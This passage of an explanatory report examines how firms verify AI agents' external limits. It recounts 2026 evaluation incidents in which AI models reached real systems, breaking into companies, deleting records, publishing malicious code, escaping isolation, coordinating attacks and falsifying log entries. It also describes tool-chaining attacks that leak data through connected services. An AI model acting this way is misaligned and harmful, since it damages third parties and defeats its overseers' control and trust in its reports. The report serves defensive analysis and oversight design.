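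These attempts are much worse at finding a narrow gap. The older, still common internet address format allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Suppose a stray rule opens a block of 65,536 of them, or one in every 65,536. A thousand attempts at random addresses would have only a 1.5% chance of hitting the block, but anyone who read the firewall's rules could see the stray rule immediately. The examiner therefore needs both the comparison and the connection tests. Neither will detect data that an allowed host passes on.

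Next, the tester tries to use each credential for actions it should not allow. For the invoice agent's credential, these would include paying $5,001, releasing a payment, editing the supplier register, reading payroll files and creating another credential. Access can also be indirect. For example, a login that cannot read payroll files may be able to edit a script that reads them. Verizon reports that in 16% of the organisations where such chains were mapped, an intruder with an ordinary account had at least an 80% chance of taking over a key administrator account or system. The tester should therefore list what the credential can change, and then what those things can do. These checks would catch an overly broad role like the one Amazon described, but not a false payment to a fraudster, because the credential allows that payment.

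Testing on a copy of the payment system is safer, but it shows only that the copy has the right settings. A few tests should run on the live system, designed to do no harm if the block fails. For example, the $5,001 payment could go to another of the firm's accounts.

To test a spending cap, someone has to trigger it. Lowering the cap makes the test cheaper, but doesn't reduce the overshoot. With a six-hour delay, an agent that spends $100 an hour would run up $604 against a $4 cap. Slowing the agent to $10 an hour would reduce the total to $64, ignoring work in progress, and the tester could work out the delay from the $60 excess. The firm can then restore the $400 cap, confirm that the system has saved it, and calculate the overshoot at full speed. The test would also expose a cap that only sends an alert. However, it measures the delay on one day, and billing data may arrive later on another.

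The firm should repeat these tests, or at least the quick ones, before each run, because a result only shows the settings at the time of the test. For an agent that works all day, a run could mean each restart and each change to its environment. Repetition matters most when each run gets a new environment. If one setup in a thousand goes wrong, a tester who creates a thousand has a 63% chance of running at least one with a fault. A script can run most of the tests, but it will miss anything its author left out and any change made after the run starts.

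Finally, someone other than the builder should check the limits. A builder who thinks the daily total covers all logins will probably test it with one login and see it work. Verizon reports that security researchers discover exposed data stores more often than anyone else does, which suggests that owners tend to overlook their own. SecurityInfoWatch's *Exposed by Design* similarly argues that compliance work alone will not uncover data stores open to the internet, and recommends technical checks from outside. An outsider may not know about an old connection that the builder would remember, so the two should work from the same inventory.

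The checker also needs the authority to stop a run. Anthropic found that some of its human reviewers had dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use too long. Those faults were mostly in the tasks and their scoring, but a firm could ignore a failed firewall test in the same way.

### Anthropic's requirements for outside testers

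Anthropic published practices for outside testers on 31 August 2026, after its models had reached real systems from a misconfigured test environment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company acknowledges that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic follows the practices itself and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. The practices do not apply to customers who use safeguarded models such as Claude Fable 5, so the invoice firm would probably not have to adopt them.

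| Practice | What it would catch or prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access by default, and allow a connection only to the model's API | Accidental contact with real systems | An escape through a flaw in the sandbox |
| Keep the API keys outside the sandbox | Theft of a key by the model | Misuse of the connection that the model is allowed to use |
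| Verify this configuration before every evaluation | A connection left open by mistake, or a setting changed since the last run | A change during the run, or a route that the check does not cover |
| Have the model analyse the sandbox for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close supervision | Gaps that the builder overlooked | Weaknesses that the model fails to find or does not report |
| Confirm that the task is solvable | A broken or offline target, which can lead a model to look for another way to finish | A model that leaves the permitted scope even though the task is solvable |
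| State the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in the prompt | Confusion about what the model may do | A model that misreads or ignores the instructions |
| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that breaks the scope | A violation in progress, including one that a wrong setting made possible | Harm that is complete before the monitor reacts, or an action that it misjudges |

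The first three rows come closest to an ordinary configuration check. Anthropic allows exceptions to the first row because some evaluations need the internet. If an exception involves an unreleased model, Anthropic and the tester will try to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. An examiner should treat such a test as a different case, because the network block is gone and the safety argument depends on how quickly and accurately the monitor works.

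Anthropic asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". Neither sentence is an external limit, but the first remains a valid instruction if someone has left a connection open. The second would then be false, and a model that relies on it may treat a real website as part of the exercise.

Anthropic's review of its own recent tests is further reason to expect misconfiguration, because even this specialist developer found wrong settings in environments it had built to contain its models. Automated monitors searched the transcripts of internal evaluations of unreleased models. In the evaluations that used the company's sandbox tools, they found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox boundary to reach outside resources it was not supposed to use. They did find that models had used various misconfigurations, though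 none of these compromised outside systems. This is the company's own account, and the monitors may have missed cases.

The practices do not require anyone other than the builder to verify the configuration, and they do not cover spending caps or payment limits, which matter less in a hacking test than in an invoice system. Their most useful addition to the six steps is the escape attempt. The invoice firm could run its agent's model in a copy of the environment, without access to real accounts, and tell it to reach a fourth host or pay $5,001. Anthropic recommends doing this without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, and telling the model to stop and report if it gets out. If the model failed repeatedly, that would be some evidence that it cannot defeat these limits. A control argument has to establish this, and a list of correct settings is not enough to do so. The firm would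 need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

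## What the 2026 test failures show about external limits

In 2026 five organisations disclosed that AI models under test had reached real systems outside the test. In the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, the testers believed they had cut off the internet but had not. OpenAI had cut it off, but its models found a way through. AISI had left the connection open on purpose, without telling the models what they must not do with it. A configuration check like the one described above could have caught the missing block in the first three cases. It would probably have passed the environments at OpenAI and AISI, because both were set up as their owners intended.

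Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. To measure a model's full ability, testers usually switch off the safeguards that stop the released version from hacking. The test environment is then the main protection for outsiders.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google: the limit was missing

Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and by the next day it had found three incidents. They covered six runs, four of which hit the same company. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of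 a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that supplied the environments.

The damage varied. After failing to finish its exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, copied the company's user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, and used one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into one company's system, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

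The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything either. In a letter to the company, Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That seems fair, since Anthropic has acknowledged that it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

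Random sampling was unlikely to find the six runs, which were about one in 23,500 of the 141,006 transcripts. A reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. In the Opus 4.7 case, the environment had a direct connection to the internet, so trying once to reach an outside address before the first run would have exposed the fault.

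Anthropic's first search was also incomplete because it relied on an AI agent that overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts included a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. In a letter of 2 September, Casar asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and the company disclosed the fourth about a week later.

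In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the stop command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also kept looking for a way to finish and took control of an unrelated third party's machine. The run ended when the model used up its token budget, so a quota did stop it, but only after it had read one person's private information.

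Anthropic next widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is good evidence that such events were rare, although it depends on Claude recognising misbehaviour by other versions of Claude.

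Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. CTV News reported that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access during a test, and that the model exploited a security flaw in another company's service.

In May, Google's Gemini models broke into three companies during a test that Irregular ran. The test was apparently misconfigured, and the models reportedly retrieved no information, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). Google learned of the intrusions at the end of July and decided it did not have to disclose them, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). The case became public only in September, when Google was one of the only AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*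 (Sabin, 2026).

Irregular supplied or ran the tests in all these cases, so the failures are not independent. They are better evidence that one supplier's mistake can affect several customers, and that a customer may not check what it has bought. The invoice firm would face the same risks if it paid another company to manage its firewall.

### OpenAI: the models defeated the limit

In July 2026, OpenAI models took an internal hacking test in an isolated environment. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the environment gave them no direct internet access. The models reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a service they were allowed to use, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They also got into accounts on four other services.

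Hugging Face's losses included some private data and credentials to its systems. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. The company quarantined the weights of the internal research model that was mainly responsible, and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

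OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other as well as offline. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures are approximate because the three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

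Once the agents could share discoveries, a limit on each one no longer bounded what they could do together. The agents also made false entries, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. A firm that offers its agent's logs as evidence should therefore store them where the agent cannot alter them.

OpenAI had tested this environment before using it and later had warnings. One of its teams saw an agent reach the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not grasp the significance. They blocked a known route, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had found another way out. When thousands of capable agents work against a limit for days, a clean test after a repair may mean only that the testers did not find the gap, although such a result would satisfy most examiners and usually should.

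The invoice agent could get out in a similar way through its three allowed hosts. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### AISI: nobody had set the limit

AISI wanted its tests to reflect what a capable human attacker could do, so it gave the agents open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge by seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

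Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These percentages are rough because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. Still, the other five models took no such action in a combined 44 runs.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

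AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider it quickly enough. According to Pinsent Masons, AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. It had not been clear to AISI that models with alignment training, which teaches them to behave as their developers intend, needed such instructions. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

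An applicant could make AISI's mistake even with accurate paperwork, as the invoice firm did when it left out a daily limit on total payments. To find such an omission, an examiner should start with the harm, such as an agent emptying the firm's account, and then look for the limit that is supposed to prevent it.

### How long the failures went unnoticed

| Tester | Network limit | When it happened | When the tester found out | How |
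|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Missing | January | August, about seven months later | Staff were gathering transcripts for METR |
| Anthropic, first three | Missing | From April | 24 July, up to about three months later | A review that OpenAI's disclosure prompted |
| Google | Missing | May | End of July, about two months later or more | Not reported |
| Meta | Missing | Not reported | By 5 August | Not reported |
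| OpenAI | Present, but defeated | Internet access from 26 May; break-in at Hugging Face from 11 July | One team in late May; the security team linked the two on 20 July | An automated alert on 19 July |
| AISI | Never set | 25 to 28 July | 28 July, within about three days | Routine monitoring of outgoing data |

AISI had the loosest limit but detected the problem fastest. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test systems and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Anthropic and Irregular expected no outgoing traffic, and for months neither noticed that there was some. A firm that declares a connection blocked should also be able to say who would receive an alert if traffic crossed it anyway.

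### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

On 30 July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. The harness is the software that runs a model in a test, and an alignment failure is a fault in how the model itself tends to behave. Anthropic had good reasons for this view, since it had given the models false information about their surroundings and they had left through an open path. The newest of the three models had also stopped on its own once it recognised that its target was real.

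That reading relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By 31 August, Anthropic had begun to describe the incidents as a failure of both operational security and alignment. In its September assessment, the company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said. It now identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and recklessness, in which they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

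Much of the new evidence came from re-running the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after editing the information in front of them:

- **Claude Mythos 5:** Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- **Claude Opus 4.7:** This model had recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited re-runs, and in none after Anthropic added a forceful note that access was prohibited.
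- **The internal research model:** Anthropic had cited this model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism. When the company replayed that moment, the model stopped only about 5% of the time.

The September diagnosis is more convincing because it does not rely on the models' statements about what they believed. Most of the July account still holds. The misunderstanding with Irregular explains how the models reached the internet, and the models' dispositions help explain what they did there. Some uncertainty remains because Anthropic was assessing its own products and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents.

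### Whether better isolation would have been enough

A firm that wants to rely on external limits can point out that Anthropic still believes proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. Anthropic is almost certainly right, and the same is probably true of the incidents at Meta and Google. At AISI, a short list of permitted download sites would have blocked at least some of the actions. On this view, when a limit fails, the firm should improve it. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) took much the same view in a letter to Meta, calling such misconfigurations "unacceptable" and urging federal testing standards and containment requirements.

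The OpenAI incident is the main difficulty for that view. OpenAI had isolated its models and tested the isolation, but the models were capable enough to get past it. Better engineering might have removed the flaws they used, but nobody could have put them on a checklist because nobody knew about them.

A well-behaved model can still provide protection when a network block fails, though nobody should rely on it alone. All the agents in AISI's tests had an open connection, yet they took no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs. Some of OpenAI's agents found the messages about the attack and declined to take part. Anthropic treats isolation as one of several layers of defence and expects any layer to fail sometimes.

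Adding layers reduces risk most when they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that a network block is missing in 1% of runs and that a model would misuse an open connection in 10% of runs. If these failures are independent, harm follows in 0.1% of runs. In Anthropic's incidents the failures were not independent, because the company mistakenly believed the network was closed and also said so in the prompt, which made real systems look like part of the exercise.

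Monitoring can also fail together with the model. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor, also an AI model, to treat the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. An applicant who lists a firewall, a monitor and a well-trained model as three layers should be ready to explain what would happen if one mistake affected all of them.

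### Applying the evidence to ordinary deployments

These incidents all happened in hacking tests, where the testers had asked the models to attack something and had switched off safeguards. The invoice firm would not ask for an attack or switch off safeguards. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its first three incidents. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same hacking test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

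Casar objected that outsiders could not test Anthropic's assurance about safeguards while the company withheld the logs. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript, which partly answers the objection. The assurance also does not cover every customer, because approved organisations use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards.

The cases are also few and include only those that somebody found and disclosed. An examiner cannot infer from them how often an external limit fails in a normal business, or how a model would behave if one did. In Anthropic's later simulations, newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, but still took some.

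Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it before OpenAI had linked the intrusion to its own models, and Google chose not to announce its case. This makes it hard to see the incidents as a stunt to advertise how powerful the models are, a possibility that Pinsent Masons notes some commentators raised.

The failures often involved tasks that an agent could not complete, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to ordinary work. In at least three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model looked elsewhere after failing to reach or break into its intended target. OpenAI's test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that its models had never solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages during the attack.

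An invoice agent will also be given tasks it cannot finish, for instance when the payment service is offline or an invoice matches no known supplier. The firm should give it a way to stop and pass the invoice to an employee, and should test that the stop command works. Anthropic's stop command failed all eight times that Opus 4.6 tried to give up.

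## Re-examining a deployment when tools and data connections are added

Suppose the invoice agent passes every check in January. In February the firm connects it to the accounts mailbox so that it can chase missing invoices. In March it gets access to the shared drive, where the purchase orders are, and in April a web search tool for looking up suppliers. Each addition takes an afternoon, and the manager who approves it compares the agent with what it was the week before. By May the agent can read most of the firm's documents and email anyone, a combination that nobody approved.

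Integration drift is the gradual widening of what a deployment can reach as people add tools and data connections after approval. A check for misconfiguration would probably miss it, because someone intended every setting.

### How an agent gains tools

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. According to the July release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month. MCP servers, like those in the AgentBound tests, supply the tools, and the client is the program that runs the agent. A tool reaches the model in five steps:

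1. The client asks each connected server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts.
3. The client puts the descriptions in front of the model.
4. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, and the client sends the request to the server.
5. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which the model reads.

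An agent can gain a tool without anyone at the firm changing anything. If a server adds a tool, it becomes visible to the model the next time the client requests the list. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), allows a server's list to change over time. A server that supports change notices should send one when this happens, but only to subscribed clients. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse any use of a tool.

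Clients can ignore the notices too. A user of the coding tool Cursor reported on its forum, in *MCP*, that the command-line version ignored them and kept the old list until the next session. This delays access to new tools, but a firm that relied on the notices to learn of changes would have missed them.

Permissions can widen in the same gradual way. A revision of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2025) added incremental consent, which lets a service request further access after the first login. An agent can start with very little access, which is good practice, and gain the rest one consent prompt at a time.

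A tool's code may also do something that its description omits. *ACaM* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool that leaks data. The model cannot detect the leak because it is given only the description, so the method in *ACaM* uses the tools' code to work out what an agent can do. That suits software the firm installs itself, but the firm will rarely have the code for a service that another company hosts.

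### Why reach grows faster than the number of tools

An examiner can draw the deployment as a graph. Each place that can hold data is a point, such as the invoice records, a mailbox or a stranger's inbox. An arrow runs from a place to the agent if the agent can read it, and from the agent to a place if the agent can write or send data there. Reachability analysis means searching this graph for routes, especially from private data to places where it should not go.

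Data is harder to trace through a deployment that contains a model than through ordinary software. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) explains that the standard tools for tracing data through code treat a model's output as opaque and cannot follow the data past that point. The paper proposes 25 labels for the ways an input can influence the output. An examiner can instead make the simpler, more cautious assumption that anything the agent reads may affect anything it does.

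On that assumption, an agent that can read *r* places and write to *s* places has *r* × *s* routes. Ten tools that each read one place and write to another give 100 routes, and an eleventh adds 21 more.

An outsider who wants to steal data through an agent needs it to read text the outsider has written, to have access to something private, and to have a way of sending it out. If the agent has *u* sources of outsiders' text, *p* stores of private data and *o* ways out, then:

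routes for theft = *u* × *p* × *o*

One tool can raise all three numbers at once, and an e-mail connector does.

### An e-mail connector for the invoice agent

In January the agent already had one of each. It read invoices written by suppliers, those invoices were private, and it could send small amounts of information out through the reference line on a payment. This leaves aside the model's provider, which receives whatever the agent reads. The table adds the mailbox and then the shared drive.

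| | January | With e-mail | With e-mail and the shared drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from outsiders | Invoices | Invoices, e-mails from anyone | The same, plus documents that outsiders share |
| Private data | Invoices | Invoices, the mailbox | The same, plus the firm's files |
| Ways out | Payment reference line | Reference line, e-mails to anyone | The same, plus shared links |
| Routes for theft | 1 | 8 | 27 |

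All the firm's original limits can still hold after the change. Suppose the accounting system's supplier runs the connector on the host that the firewall already allows. The agent still contacts three hosts, spends under $400 a day and prepares no payment above $5,000. The agent's own credential has not changed, and the accounting system holds the new one for the mailbox. This answers a strict examiner who might object that the application declared only one credential.

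A fraudster posing as an auditor now writes to the mailbox and asks for copies of last year's invoices, and the agent sends them. This costs a few cents in model usage and moves no money, and the firewall records another connection to the accounting system. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes the same chain, in which a tool that reads files is followed by one that sends e-mail. Each operation looks legitimate on its own, so the theft is visible only in the pattern. The model might refuse the request, but the firm has no evidence that it would.

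Removing an ability also removes the routes it added. If the connector could read mail but not send it, the number of routes would fall from eight to four, and the outgoing channel that can carry the most information would be gone. The count is only a warning, though, because a short reference line and an e-mail of unlimited length count equally.

### How combinations arise in practice

Very few MCP servers are dangerous in this way on their own. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 servers and found 121 with a tool that takes in outside text, 149 with one that reaches private data and 89 with one that can send data out. Only two had all three, so a firm that vetted servers one at a time would almost never see the full combination. But there are about 1.6 million ways to create it by choosing a server for each role from those groups.

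*Trivial Trojans* (2025) demonstrated one such pairing by connecting a weather server and a banking server to the same assistant. The weather server could not query the bank's data directly, but it could send the assistant instructions to do so, which let the researchers extract banking data.

Few servers request clearly excessive access. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official public registry and flagged 127 for over-broad access. When Kraishan checked 42 of those findings by hand, only 10 were real, which lowers the estimate to about 0.2% of servers. Roughly another 0.5% passed a caller's credential on to another service. The scanner recognises only certain patterns in code, so the true figures may be higher. Still, they suggest that when an agent has too much access, the person who assembled it is more often responsible than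 the author of any one tool.

The arithmetic matters much less for an agent with a very general tool. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) analysed a session of a coding agent that started with 43 tools. Those tools could already produce all ten kinds of effect in the analysis, such as writing files or using the network, so the tools it could load later were convenient but added no new kinds of effect. Blocking tools by name also did little to limit the agent, because five of the ten effects remained available through the shell, a tool that runs any command. The exact numbers deserve little weight because they come from a single session and the agent itself classified the tools from their descriptions.

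Counting the effects an agent can have is more useful than counting its tools, because that coding agent could gain 20 tools without reaching anything new, while one connector is enough to make the invoice agent a different system.

### How often connected services change

Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers with more than one. About 51% had changed their description, software packages or address, and 41% had made at least one change "silently", without changing any identifier. Most of the latter probably just reworded a description. More seriously, 370 servers moved to a different host while keeping their name in the registry. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

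Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and reported much lower figures. Only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and three-quarters did not change during the study. But Kraishan's 51% excludes servers with a single version. As a share of the whole registry, it is 21%, close to the quarter of entries that changed in Bharti's data. At Bharti's 30-day rate, a firm connected to five typical servers would have about a 47% chance of seeing at least one entry change in any 30 days.

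Neither study observed what the tools do, because the registry does not store tool definitions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, tested tool behaviour on a small scale by sending the same inputs to 59 tools on 16 servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to give different responses even though the researchers had fixed the version. These changes may be harmless, but a firm that had fixed the version would have assumed there were none.

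### The Salesloft Drift thefts

A connection can become dangerous even if its tools don't change. In 2024, the sales-software company Salesloft bought Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites. Many companies using Drift connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift held an access token for each connection. The Record reported that an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub from March to June 2025, got into Drift's cloud environment, and stole customers' tokens.

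*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thief used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. The thief seems to have mainly wanted to find more passwords and keys in the data. The thief also used tokens for a separate Drift e-mail integration to get into a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

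One of them was Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that used Drift to let website visitors contact it. Cloudflare (2025) found that the intruder entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and, five days later, copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had pasted secrets into some of those cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens there. It learned of the theft on 23 August. Few people approving a website chat box would have listed customers' API tokens among the things it could reach, but a graph that followed the connection into Salesforce might have led someone to ask whether it could reach them.

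No AI model misbehaved in this case, and the theft did not depend on any new tool, so an automatic comparison with an approved tool list would have found nothing wrong. A narrower token would have helped, and an alert on large exports might have. For some victims, a token expiry date might have been enough. SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes the security company as a former customer of Salesloft and Drift, yet the company still had a working token to revoke when it heard about the thefts.

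Cloudflare then disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account, reconnected them with new secrets, and began replacing those secrets weekly. Weekly replacement might not have stopped this intruder, who needed only five days and, if still inside the supplier's systems, could have taken the new secrets too.

### A signed list and an automatic comparison

To control drift, the firm first needs a list of what the examiner approved. For each tool, the list should give the server's address and version, the description and inputs, the permissions, what the tool can read, write and send, who at the firm is responsible for it, and when its approval ends. Some suppliers may sign their own tool definitions, using a scheme that Zhou and Zhang describe. A supplier's signature identifies the publisher, but only the firm can vouch for the combination of tools, so someone at the firm other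 than the person who adds the tools should sign the whole list. The agent should not be able to access the signing key.

A gateway between the agent and its servers can then compare the live tools with the list before each run and at regular intervals during it:

1. The gateway requests each server's tool list using the agent's own credential, because a server may offer different tools to different callers.
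2. It computes a hash of each definition, a short fingerprint that changes if any character does, and compares it with the signed one.
3. It hides any new or altered tool from the model until someone approves it.
4. It redraws the graph and compares the routes with those in the last version the examiner approved.

The baseline in the fourth step matters most. The manager in the opening example compared the agent with the previous week's version, and each change looked small. Comparing it with January's version would have shown all the additions together.

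The software must prepare the text the same way each time, or it will raise false alarms. In a scanner Bharti operates, 34 of 781 apparent changes were differences in blank spaces.

Hashing a tool's definition does not detect changes to its code if the description stays the same. To detect those changes, the firm could use the method of Chen and colleagues, recording the tool's answers to a set of test inputs at approval and later repeating some of the inputs without warning. In a test with 16 tasks and secretly altered tools, this check reduced the number of corrupted tasks from 15 to 9. It misses changes that the test inputs do not trigger, and it cannot detect a tool that answers normally while copying the data elsewhere.

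The gateway should also close each connection after a set period, such as 90 days, unless the responsible person renews it, so that forgotten connections do not stay open indefinitely. The firm must also revoke the connection's token at the service that issued it, because a thief with a copy could use it without going through the gateway.

### Triggers for re-examination

| Change since the approved list | Response |
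|---|---|
| A new source of outsiders' text, store of private data or way out | Full re-examination before the agent uses it |
| A tool that runs any command or starts other agents | Full re-examination, on the assumption that the agent can produce every effect |
| Wider permissions on an existing connection | Re-examination of every route through that connection |
| A server's move to a different host | Disconnection until the firm confirms who runs the new host |
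| Different answers to the same test inputs | Suspension of the tool while the firm investigates |
| A reworded description | Review by a person, because the model reads it as guidance |
| A new tool that adds no route or permission | An entry in the record, which the examiner can sample later |
| An expiry date without a renewal | Disconnection and revocation of the token |

Kraishan likewise recommends fresh consent when a server moves to another host. The fifth row will produce some false alarms, since a tool that reports exchange rates ought to give different answers on different days, so the firm should choose test inputs with stable answers.

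### Approving every change or classes of change

Re-approving every change is the safest rule on paper, but a regulator would have too many changes to review. On a typical day, about 1.5% of the registry entries in Bharti's study changed in some way. A company connected to 50 such servers would see about 22 changes a month, about three of them to descriptions, which its own staff could handle. A regulator responsible for 10,000 such companies would receive about 220,000 notices a month, most of them trivial, and officials would soon be approving them unread. The registry consists largely of new and little-known projects, so these rates may be too high for established suppliers.

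Waiting for approval also carries a safety risk. If a supplier fixes a security flaw and the fix needs approval, the agent must either stop or keep running the flawed version in the meantime. A firm often cannot keep the old version of a hosted service, because the supplier replaces it for everyone at once.

Re-checking a server's description when its hash changes works better than watching only the servers that change most. Bharti ranked servers by their past changes and re-checked the top 5%. This caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed, and it missed all new servers, which accounted for roughly half of all description changes. Across the registry of about 19,000 servers, re-checking on hash changes takes 39 checks a day, compared with about 2,700 a day to re-read everything weekly. Bharti recommends combining hash checks with an occasional full sweep.

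The better rule is for the firm to check every change automatically and for the examiner to approve classes of change, perhaps in a change control plan. "Read-only tools" is too broad a class, because a tool that only reads web pages takes in text from strangers and can leak data through the addresses it requests. A class based on effects is harder to abuse. It could cover any tool that adds no new source of outside text, private data store, way to send data out, or permission. That would include a second tool for reading the same invoices but exclude the mailbox.

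The firm would be classifying its own changes and has an interest in calling them minor, so the examiner should inspect a random sample of them. The examiner should also set a date for a full re-examination even if nothing has triggered one, because many minor changes could together amount to a major one. For instance, ten harmless tools could make the agent reliable enough that employees stop checking its payments.

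### Early signs of drift

Unusual exports and logins from unfamiliar places are worth monitoring, as Cloudflare recommends, but by the time they appear, someone may already be misusing the access. Signs of drift usually appear earlier in the firm's own records, including temporary permissions that are no longer needed, connections that no one is responsible for, tools the agent has not used for months, and repeated requests for wider access.

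Growth in a supplier's tool list is another sign, though a common one. Among the 861 servers whose registry descriptions gave a tool count, Bharti recorded 248 increases, including a jump from 8 to 27 in a day, and 17 decreases. Frequent silent changes may also point to careless maintenance. Servers with such changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious security finding in Kraishan's scan, although this is a correlation and the scanner makes mistakes.

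The invoice firm would have had its earliest warning from the number of routes, which would have risen from one to eight on the day in February when somebody connected the mailbox, before the agent had read any e-mail.

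## Controlling what deployers change, and the example of medical devices

In June the invoice firm takes on a builder whose bills reach $40,000, and a manager raises the agent's payment limit from $5,000 to $50,000. In July the personnel department starts using the agent to sort job applications by saving them in the folder where it looks for invoices. Nobody has added a tool or a data connection, so a check for integration drift would not detect either change. If the agent then sends $45,000 to a fraudster or rejects applicants unfairly, someone has to be held responsible, and the firm, rather than the developer that trained the model, raised the limit and changed the agent's purpose.

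Deployers usually control external limits and often have good business reasons to loosen them. American medical device law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device for a stated use, but doctors can then use it for other purposes.

### Intended use and labelling

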